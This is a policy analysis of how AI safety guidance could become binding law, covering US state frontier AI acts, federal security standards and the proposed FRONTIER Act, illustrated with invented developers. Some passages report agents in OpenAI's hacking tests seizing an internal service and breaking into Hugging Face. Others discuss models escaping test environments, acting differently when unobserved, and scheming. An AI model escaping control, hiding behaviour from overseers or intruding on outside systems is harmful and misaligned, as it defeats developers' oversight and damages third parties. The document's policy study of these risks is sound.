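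Because the acts are so similar, one framework can serve for all three states, with extra detail for New York and an audit for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. (Whether a federal law should also displace the state acts is a separate dispute.)

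The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The total could grow if a court counted many violations, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state acts do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. But a court's finding that a leading developer had broken its own safety promises would probably cost the company more in lost customers and new lawsuits than the fine would.

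## By what legal routes can guidance become a binding rule?

California, New York and Illinois have made companies' own promises binding. Governments can also make NIST's advice binding, and most of the precedents for this come from computer security.

### Standards that bind federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) governs the security of the government's own computers. By law, NIST drafts standards, including minimum requirements for systems that agencies or their contractors run. The commerce secretary then has six months to decide whether to issue a proposed standard. Title 40 of the U.S. Code makes the minimum security standards "compulsory and binding". The president can reject or change a standard but can't delegate that power. An agency can set stricter standards for itself.

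*Federal agency responsibilities* (U.S. Code, 2023) makes the head of each agency responsible for complying. The agency must test its security at least once a year and notify Congress within seven days of concluding that a major incident has occurred. It must also get an independent evaluation every year and send the results to the OMB director.

One of the binding standards, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. Congress could add AI safety tests to this system, and a future OMB director could not cancel those tests as easily as a memorandum. But FISMA applies only to systems that agencies use or that others run for them. It could cover a benefits office's chatbot but not the public version of the same model. FISMA also sets no fine for an agency that violates it.

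### Incorporation by reference

A regulator can make a document binding on private companies by naming it in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The rule must give the document's title, date and edition and state that the document is a requirement, according to the eCFR, the online version of federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the requirement to the approved edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." To adopt a new edition, an agency must publish a notice of the change, according to Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

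Rules therefore tend to fall behind the standards they cite. When the federal workplace safety agency updated its rule on protective eyewear in 2016, it added the 2010 edition of an industry standard, although a 2015 edition already existed. According to a 1979 notice in the Federal Register, some agencies had ignored the limit and were enforcing later editions than the ones in their rules, so a company that followed the printed rule could still be in trouble. The notice concluded that the best remedy was to withdraw every existing approval and have agencies apply again.

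NIST calls version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework a "living document" and is already revising it. A rule that incorporated version 1.0 would still require that version after NIST had finished version 2.0.

Congress could avoid this by writing "the most recent version" into a statute, because the limit on editions applies only to agencies' rules. But NIST could then change companies' legal duties by publishing a new document, without the procedure that a regulator must follow. The White House has told NIST to remove some subjects from the framework, and under such a statute an instruction like that would change the law. The statute would also need to cover successor documents, since NIST has renamed the framework the SI Risk Management Framework.

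### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects those who follow a named standard from some legal claims. Ohio was the first state to reward companies for good cybersecurity in this way instead of punishing them for failing to follow a particular framework, according to LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, in effect since November 2018, a company can defend itself against a data breach lawsuit by showing that its written security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include several NIST documents. The law deals sensibly with later editions by giving companies one year to adopt a final revision.

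Texas applied the idea to AI in an act that took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits, among other things, building or deploying AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, and can reach $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

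Under the Texas act, a company isn't liable for a violation that it finds through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The AI RMF itself would presumably qualify. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out that the same protection covers violations a company finds through testing or feedback, even if it follows no framework. Every company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The act therefore gives companies little extra reason to follow NIST, whereas Ohio's defense can defeat a whole lawsuit.

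The value of a safe harbor depends on the standard it uses. The bank that tolerated wrong fees in 5% of its chatbot's answers could document every outcome in the AI RMF and then ask for protection from claims by the customers it had misled. Ohio's safe harbor has less of this problem because it relies on documents such as SP 800-53, which list specific controls. For AI, a legislature would do better to tie the protection to a stated test result than to the AI RMF as a whole.

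### Rules written by an agency

Congress can also set a goal and tell an agency to write the detailed rules. After public comment, the agency has to answer the important objections and give reasons for its final rule. In 1966, for example, Congress ordered federal safety standards for cars and required the standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". The first standards were due by January 31, 1967, and the government met that deadline by relying on existing standards.

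An agency could treat NIST's draft on automated testing the same way. After hearing from developers and critics, it could make some practices compulsory, drop others and add the pass marks that NIST leaves out. The FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on rulemaking. This route can apply to every developer, and the agency can update its rules without a new vote in Congress, but it is slow and opponents can challenge each rule in court.

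### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can also require its suppliers to follow a standard. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a NIST security document. A contractor that lies about its compliance can be sued for defrauding the government. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle such a case. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the standard and did not correct it for almost a year after a consultant put the true score at -142.

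The department's standard contract clause required whichever version of SP 800-171 was current when the department asked for bids. In May 2024, less than two weeks before NIST published a third revision, the department kept the requirement at the second revision.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would extend this approach to AI. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on such models for sensitive work. Khan (2026), in a critique of the same title from the Institute for Security and Technology, considers this one of the blueprint's more enforceable proposals because the government fully controls its own purchases. But the proposal requires a recognized evaluation, which doesn't exist yet, and could leave agencies with only a few established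 companies to buy from. A developer could also avoid the condition by not selling to the government.

### One NIST subcategory rewritten as a duty

Whichever route lawmakers choose, they have to turn NIST's general language into a rule that a company can violate. Measure 2.6 in NIST's framework begins, "The AI system is evaluated regularly for safety risks". It doesn't specify who must evaluate the system, and "regularly" could mean every week or every five years. The version below fills these gaps with Tern Labs' limit of 0.5% and the thresholds in the state acts.

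| Question | Measure 2.6 | Statutory duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Not stated | A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| On what trigger? | Deployment, then "regularly" | The first public release, and the release of any retrained version |
| By when? | Not stated | 30 days before release, and every year afterwards |
| To what standard? | The organization's own risk tolerance | With 95% confidence, no more than 0.5% of dangerous test requests get through the safeguards |
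| With what proof? | Safety metrics that the organization chooses | Full results and logs, and a repeat test by someone with no financial interest in the developer |
| Before which regulator? | None | The Commerce Department, with CAISI choosing the test requests |
| Under what sanction? | None | An order to delay the release, and a court penalty of up to $1 million a day |

Small choices of wording can decide whether a company passes. Tern 5's safeguards let through 7 of 2,000 dangerous requests, or 0.35%, which met Tern's own limit. The statutory test requires Tern to show "with 95% confidence" that the true rate is below 0.5%. Tern would fail because, with so few failures, the true rate could be as high as about 0.66%. If the statute left out the words "with 95% confidence", Tern could release the model at once. To pass the test as written, Tern could let through at most 4 of 2,000 requests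 or, if its failure rate stayed at 0.35%, would need to test about 7,000.

The new wording sets a minimum level of safety that the company can't lower by itself. Every large developer takes the same test, so outsiders can compare the results, and a regulator can act before anyone gets hurt.

The duty also covers only one kind of failure in a few companies' models, whereas Measure 2.6 covers every safety risk that an organization has identified, in any kind of AI system. NIST also wants a system to "fail safely", but the duty omits this because no agreed test exists for a general-purpose model. A developer might tune its classifier to the regulator's requests and neglect other dangers. Under Measure 1.1, another subcategory, organizations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. As a partial remedy, a statute could require developers to file that list with their test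 results.

Congress would also have to decide whether to set the 0.5% figure itself or leave it to the Commerce Department. The department could respond faster to new evidence, but a developer could argue in court that the department had exceeded its powers.

### Limits that courts would apply

#### Agency powers after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If a statute required only "adequate safeguards" and the Commerce Department announced that this meant a failure rate of 0.5%, a court could disagree.

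But the Court also recognized that Congress may deliberately give an agency discretion. When it does, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. A statute that told the department to "set by rule the maximum failure rate" would therefore be much safer from legal challenge. Clear wording matters even more for a power to delay releases, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance.

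#### Rules written by private bodies

Congress can't simply hand its power to an industry group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours for their competitors. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 2022 to rule against a law that let a private body write national safety rules for horse racing. Congress then gave the Federal Trade Commission power to change those rules, and another appeals court upheld the revised law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

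NIST is a public body, so this objection would not apply to a law based on its documents. It could apply to a law based on the scale for scoring jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Commerce Department could review and adopt a particular version of the scale, but a law that bound every developer to any later version the companies wrote would be vulnerable to the objection.

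#### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. They are stricter when a law makes a company state opinions on a disputed subject.

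In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. In November 2025, the same court temporarily blocked a California law that required companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but it let a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions go ahead. A month later, xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets.

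A statement that 7 of 2,000 requests got through is factual, and a developer would struggle to call it an opinion. A requirement to publish an essay on how the company defines and weighs catastrophic risk is easier to challenge, so the frameworks that the state acts require may face more legal risk than test results. A confidential report to a regulator would probably raise fewer problems than a public one, but outsiders would learn less from it. No court appears to have decided whether a state can compel a developer to publish a frontier framework.

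### Duties that depend on missing tests

Khan's main criticism of the blueprint that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026 is that a duty can survive all these challenges and still be useless if nobody knows how to measure compliance. OpenAI proposed that Congress build a national law on what states have already developed, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Writing for OpenAI in July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were moving the country toward a common baseline.

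The blueprint goes beyond those laws. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend fixes, but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI wanted a civilian body in this role, while the White House had chosen the NSA.

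Khan argues that the blueprint's duties are steps in a sequence, and that it skips the early ones. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although several duties depend on it, and few auditors are qualified to examine a frontier developer. These methods and institutions would take years to build, but Congress could displace state laws in a day. For some of that time, developers might face neither working federal duties nor the old state ones.

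The precedent Khan cites is a 2022 law that directed CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to require reports of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and by June 2026 the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Defining a "critical safety incident" for AI could take as long.

The blueprint partly addresses this criticism. It would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory only "once" the center had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI wants Congress to add new responsibilities gradually, which would avoid giving the center duties it can't carry out. But the blueprint sets no date and doesn't say who would decide that CAISI is ready, so Congress could postpone the evaluations indefinitely by underfunding the center.

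Supporters of early legislation can reply that laws often bring about the measurements they need. Congress passed the first version of FISMA in December 2002, before NIST had written the minimum standards that agencies would have to meet. NIST published them in March 2006. In a 1972 case even closer to the AI problem, Chrysler and other carmakers challenged a rule that required automatic crash protection, such as air bags, partly because the technology wasn't ready. The court held that the government could require companies to develop new technology, but sent the rule back because the government had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results. In 1973 the government adopted detailed specifications for a standard dummy.

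That case supports both sides, because the government could demand technology that did not yet exist but could not enforce a pass mark without a reliable test. Building a dummy was easier than measuring loss of control, because engineers already knew what a human body was like. A strict deadline might force CAISI to publish a test for loss of control, but the test could still be poor.

Khan's criticism therefore applies most strongly to pass marks for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, and much less to duties that need no new science. Khan considers transparency reports and whistleblower protection relatively easy to legislate because good examples already exist. Developers can also already test safeguards against jailbreaks, as Tern did, even if they disagree about the right limit.

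For risks that are harder to measure, Congress could require developers to report their best available measurements while CAISI works toward a deadline for a common method. Congress would also have to decide what happens if CAISI is late. Under OpenAI's plan, an overloaded CAISI would let models through unexamined, so Khan writes that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan suggests a limited extension instead. That could delay a harmless model by some weeks, but developers would no longer benefit from CAISI's lack of staff.

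## How would the FRONTIER Act turn a safety protocol into legal duties?

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed federal attempt to turn safety protocols into legal duties. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Like the state acts, it would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Unlike California's, it would also have a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks and let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop using a dangerous model.

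Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Obernolte wanted to concentrate oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Scott Franklin, another Republican, argued tying the rules to spending on AI would spare startups. Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, said developers would get "a single, clear national standard". Republican Erin Houchin called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass in this Congress.

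### Which developers the bill covers

The bill uses California's definition of a frontier AI framework and sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. These totals include affiliates' revenue and spending and are recalculated on the first day of every month. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

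*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. The essay welcomes the spending test because a test based only on revenue would miss a rich laboratory with no product. But the bill only partly closes that gap, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework. Congress could fix this by letting high enough spending alone qualify a company for a higher tier.

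The thresholds have a second weakness. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would review them at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper chips bring harmless models above 10^26 operations, but the official couldn't lower them if better training methods made smaller training runs dangerous. Suppose that each year, such methods let developers reach the same abilities with a third of the computing needed the year before. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations this year, an equally capable one would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, and the law wouldn't cover it.

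The bill also requires the under secretary to set the thresholds to cover every developer whose activities pose a catastrophic risk, which may be impossible without the power to lower them. The Canary essay proposes reversing the rule so that the official could lower the compute threshold instead. There is a reasonable case for limiting that power, since an official who could lower the threshold freely could extend the law to many more companies without a vote in Congress. Allowing the official to lower it by a fixed amount, with notice to Congress, would address both concerns.

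### What a framework must contain

A large developer would have to publish a framework and start complying with it within a year of the law's enactment or 90 days of first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later. The nine required topics largely match those in the state acts, from outside standards and capability thresholds to incident response and internal governance, but no separate item covers applying safeguards. The item on release decisions refers to a review of "such mitigation", although no earlier item requires the developer to describe any. This looks like a drafting error. A court could probably infer the requirement from the definition of a framework, which includes mitigation, but Congress would do better to restore the missing item.

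The bill's main improvement on California's law is that the under secretary must issue minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. These rules could require a developer to state a failure rate for its safeguards, for example, and they could make xAI replace its cursory framework. The same deadline applies to rules for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), the outside assessors that very large developers must hire, and to rules defining which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

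That last set matters because a developer that made a "substantial modification" to a model would need to publish a new transparency report. The bill defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. If Tern Labs retrained Tern 5 and it became much better at biology, the company might argue that it was deploying the same model in the same way. The rules would need to define a large gain in ability as a substantial modification.

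Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that creates the duty to write a framework doesn't mention them. The fines in that section apply to violations of "this section", and the under secretary's rules come under a different one. A developer with a vague framework could therefore argue that it had covered all nine topics and owed no fine. Adding one sentence to the bill would settle whether such a developer could be fined.

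As under the state acts, a developer could change its framework without permission if it published a justification within 30 days. But under the federal bill, the new version would also have to meet the minimum requirements. If those included a maximum failure rate, Tern couldn't raise its limit above that rate just before a launch.

### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, would have to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed a new model. The report would contain much the same information as the state acts require. A developer could leave out trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but it would have to describe and justify each omission and send the under secretary the full text.

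A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing its report if it sent it to the under secretary by the time of that release. This would suit a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of defenders. The government would also get a written account of such a model before the public knew much about it.

The bill forbids developers from knowingly making false statements in these reports, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban doesn't cover frameworks or incident reports. Lying to the government is already a federal crime, so a developer that sent the under secretary a false incident report could still face charges. A misleading claim in a public framework would be harder to punish under the bill, though it could do just as much harm.

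### Incident reports

The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state acts, but it drops the requirement that unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control of a model result in death or injury. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

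These changes could have mattered in the Hugging Face case. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents started breaking into Hugging Face. An official who read it could have asked why OpenAI had already resumed its hacking tests.

But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have replied that it regained control by taking the service offline. The Canary essay reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends that the sponsors say so in the bill. The federal guidance of October 2026 on "control incidents" could supply the wording. The essay also warns that, under a duty to report escapes, developers could have fewer to report either because they trained their models not to try or because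 they ended up with models that try only when nobody is watching.

The under secretary would also have little power to follow up. A report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the under secretary requires more by regulation. The essay compares this with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board can use subpoenas to investigate crashes. The FRONTIER Act provides no subpoena power. After an incident, the under secretary could order an outside assessment of a very large developer, and so would not depend entirely on that company's own account, but could not do this for smaller developers.

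Houchin's remark about closed doors does not describe the bill well. Incident reports would be confidential, and Congress and the president would receive only anonymous, combined information about them once a year, starting by January 1, 2028. State attorneys general could ask for the reports themselves, but other outsiders would not learn which company had lost control of a model. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report might help an attacker and companies may be more candid in private. The under secretary could still publish a short account of each incident after the developer had fixed the cause.

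### Three developers and a late report

The example below shows which tiers Tern Labs and two other invented companies fall into. All three have trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Each then releases a new model and publishes its transparency report 40 days late.

| | Wren Research | Tern Labs | Condor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $20 million | $2.4 billion | $60 billion |
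| AI spending over 36 months | $3 billion | $6 billion | $90 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Transparency and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and regular summaries of internal risks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing assessment by an IVO | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for the late report | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
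| Fine as a share of average annual revenue | 600% | 5% | 0.2% |

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 40-day violation could cost $40 million. Unlike the state acts, the federal bill also applies these fines to smaller frontier developers. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports could sue under the bill.

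Wren has the fewest duties but would owe the largest fine relative to revenue. Its fine would be six times its average annual revenue, though only 4% of what it spends on AI each year. Condor would owe about as much as it earns in 18 hours. If it failed to publish the report for a full year, it would owe $365 million, or 1.8% of its annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales would be $600 million for Condor, however short the delay. A cap based on revenue or spending would deter the largest companies better than a flat daily amount.

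### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In a provisional order, the secretary would have to name the model, describe the danger, state the preliminary grounds for the order and set the conditions for lifting it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could waive that step in writing if the danger was too urgent.

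Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Condor on March 1. Condor has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Condor asks on the last day, the decision is due by April 10, and the provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest. To keep the model offline, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before then. A final order issued on April 14 would lapse on July 13 unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

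Condor could also ask at any time for the secretary to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days. The secretary would have to lift it once Condor met the conditions or the imminent risk had passed. The order would cover modified copies of the model and, unless the secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so Condor couldn't escape it by making a small change and renaming the model. Violations could cost $10 million a day. If Condor ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days, it could owe $450 million, which is 2.25% of its annual revenue. Anyone who willfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison.

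Condor could bring only constitutional claims against the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful but would not decide from scratch whether the model was dangerous.

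This procedure would be a clear improvement on the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. The company would have received written grounds, conditions for getting its models back and a hearing, and congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days. But the bill requires the secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. If the 18 days of controls on Anthropic had been imposed by a provisional order, they could have ended before any court considered whether the order was lawful, and the public might have seen only the decision to lift it.

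To keep officials from going around these safeguards, the bill would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by other means on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might give another reason to avoid this ban. The June directive was legally based on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and the Commerce Department could argue that this differs from catastrophic risk. The ban covers actions taken "in substantial part" on catastrophic-risk grounds, so a court could look beyond the stated reason, but it would need evidence of officials' actual concerns.

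### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge very large developers by whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In simple terms, a model passes if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

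Suppose Condor's new model has expected benefits of $20 billion and, with its current safeguards, a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a better classifier would halve the risk for $100 million. It would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion, 50 times its cost, but the definition would not require Condor to add it because the model already passes. If the expected benefits rose to $50 billion, Condor could let the chance of catastrophe rise to almost 5%.

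The test has some merit. Federal agencies routinely weigh costs against benefits, and a standard that ignored benefits might block a model that could speed up the search for new medicines. The test also requires someone other than the developer to consider whether the danger is worth accepting, which NIST's guidance doesn't do. But nobody can estimate p well. If Condor's assessor put it at 3% instead of 1%, the same model would fail, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is right. Much of the benefit would also go to Condor and its customers, while the risk would fall on everyone.

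Congress could keep the test and add a second one requiring developers to adopt any further safeguard that reduces expected loss by more than it costs. Condor would then have to install the classifier, and the assessor could compare individual safeguards without first deciding how much the whole model is worth to society.

A model that failed the existing test could still stay on the market. The assessor would recommend corrective action, and Condor would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill would fine Condor for failing to reply or for lying about its plans, but no clause makes it a violation to leave the problem unfixed. The government's only direct power over the model would be an emergency order, which would require a present or impending catastrophic risk. A serious weakness that might lead to disaster in two years would probably not qualify.

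### The office that would run it

The under secretary would write the three sets of rules, collect incident reports, license assessors and keep the register of developers. The bill creates this position in one line of its definitions section. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique published soon after the bill, points out that the text contains no budget, no special hiring authority and no mention of CAISI, which already has staff who test models. The discussion draft that preceded the bill would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The bill would charge developers fees only to cover the cost of the register.

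The 180-day deadline makes this worse, because in that time the commerce secretary would have to choose an official, who would then have to hire staff, draft three sets of rules, and take and answer public comments. CISA has already missed its deadline for a single rule on reporting cyberattacks. If the under secretary was late with the minimum requirements, large developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, but under much the same loose standard as in California. The assessment duty would not start until a year after the first capable IVO got its license, so a delay in licensing would postpone that duty too.

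The secretary alone would also appoint the under secretary, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. An official who depended on the secretary for the job might hesitate to set strict rules for a company the administration favored. The critique also notes broken cross-references, which are easy to correct, unlike the office's lack of money. For example, the bill refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered.

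### Harms below the threshold

Emergency orders and IVO assessments apply only to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither would apply to a model likely to cause 40 deaths at once, or to one that stole $100,000 from each of 20,000 people in separate frauds, although the total would be $2 billion. Losses in share value don't count as property damage.

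The bill also deliberately leaves out discrimination in hiring, harm to distressed teenagers and most other damage that ordinary AI systems do. A narrow law is easier to pass and enforce, and other laws can deal with harms that depend on how a deployer uses a model. But the $1 billion threshold is hard to defend for orders that require a developer to fix a known danger. A lower threshold for those orders, with the current one kept for shutting a model down, would match the severity of the remedy to the harm.

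Anyone could send the under secretary a confidential report of a danger, but the bill doesn't protect employees who do so from being fired. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the bill for lacking any route for whistleblowers. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a lawyer at Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, which had criticized the earlier draft, called the bill the best proposal so far.

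### The November update and the bill's status

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The full text could close several gaps in the July version.

The July text covers a model that escapes its developer's control but not one that tries to escape and fails. Reports of near misses would give the government earlier warning and many more cases to learn from. They could also overwhelm a small office, since a developer might record thousands of blocked attempts during one round of hacking tests. A workable rule would require developers to report serious attempts promptly and the number of other attempts at regular intervals.

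A power to issue corrective orders could give the government an option between an assessor's recommendation and a shutdown. For example, the government could order Condor to install the better classifier by a set date while its model stayed available. But the new power would add little if it still required an imminent catastrophic risk, because the July text already lets the secretary restrict part of a model's use and describe the fix that would end the restriction.

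Requiring Senate confirmation of the under secretary would give Congress a chance to question the nominee, but it could also leave the post empty for months while the law's deadlines approached. To address this, Congress could start the 180-day period on the date of confirmation or let an acting official begin the work.

The bill has made little visible progress since July. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in September. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, announced in Office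 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

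## What other designs are before Congress, and what is the case for no new statute?

The FRONTIER Act is based on a framework that the developer writes, while other proposals are based on a government test, a general duty to be careful, a license or a right to sue. They differ greatly in how much a protocol like Tern Labs' would count.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Role of its own protocol | Stage in early December 2026 |
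|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing | None | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Warner bill | Give the government access 45 days before release | None in the access duty | Blocked on September 29 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Take reasonable steps to prevent a catastrophe | Evidence | No published text |
| SAFE AI Act | Have a safety framework and meet government standards | A condition, but not enough by itself | Discussion draft of December 2 |
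| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Probably evidence for approval | Announced on December 3 |
| Liability bills | Pay for harm | Evidence | One introduced, one in draft |

### Government testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first of these bills in 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

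The bill has no revenue threshold and no maximum fine. Wren Research, the small invented company that published a report 40 days late, could owe at most $40 million for that under the FRONTIER Act. If it refused to take part for 40 days under this bill, it would owe at least that much.

The department would test how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as loss of control, scheming or a threat to critical infrastructure. The bill also counts attempts, so it covers the failed escapes that the FRONTIER Act's July text leaves out. But it defines loss of control to include any departure from the designers' rules, so a chatbot that swears after its developer told it not to would fall into the same category as an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

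Under the bill, the developer would get a formal report on the model's risks but could release the model whatever the findings. Tern Labs could have no safety framework, take part in the tests, do badly and still launch legally. The program is mainly a way for Congress to collect evidence. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

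*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the bill a great first step. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, mainly objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill is slightly stronger than that, because it covers a company that has taken steps to start a training run, so the secretary could ask for materials at that point. But the company would not have to volunteer them. The ban also applies only to release outside the company, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's internal tests.

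Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create a safety board and give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Opponents blocked the bill on September 29, the day six companies signed the Joint Commitment.

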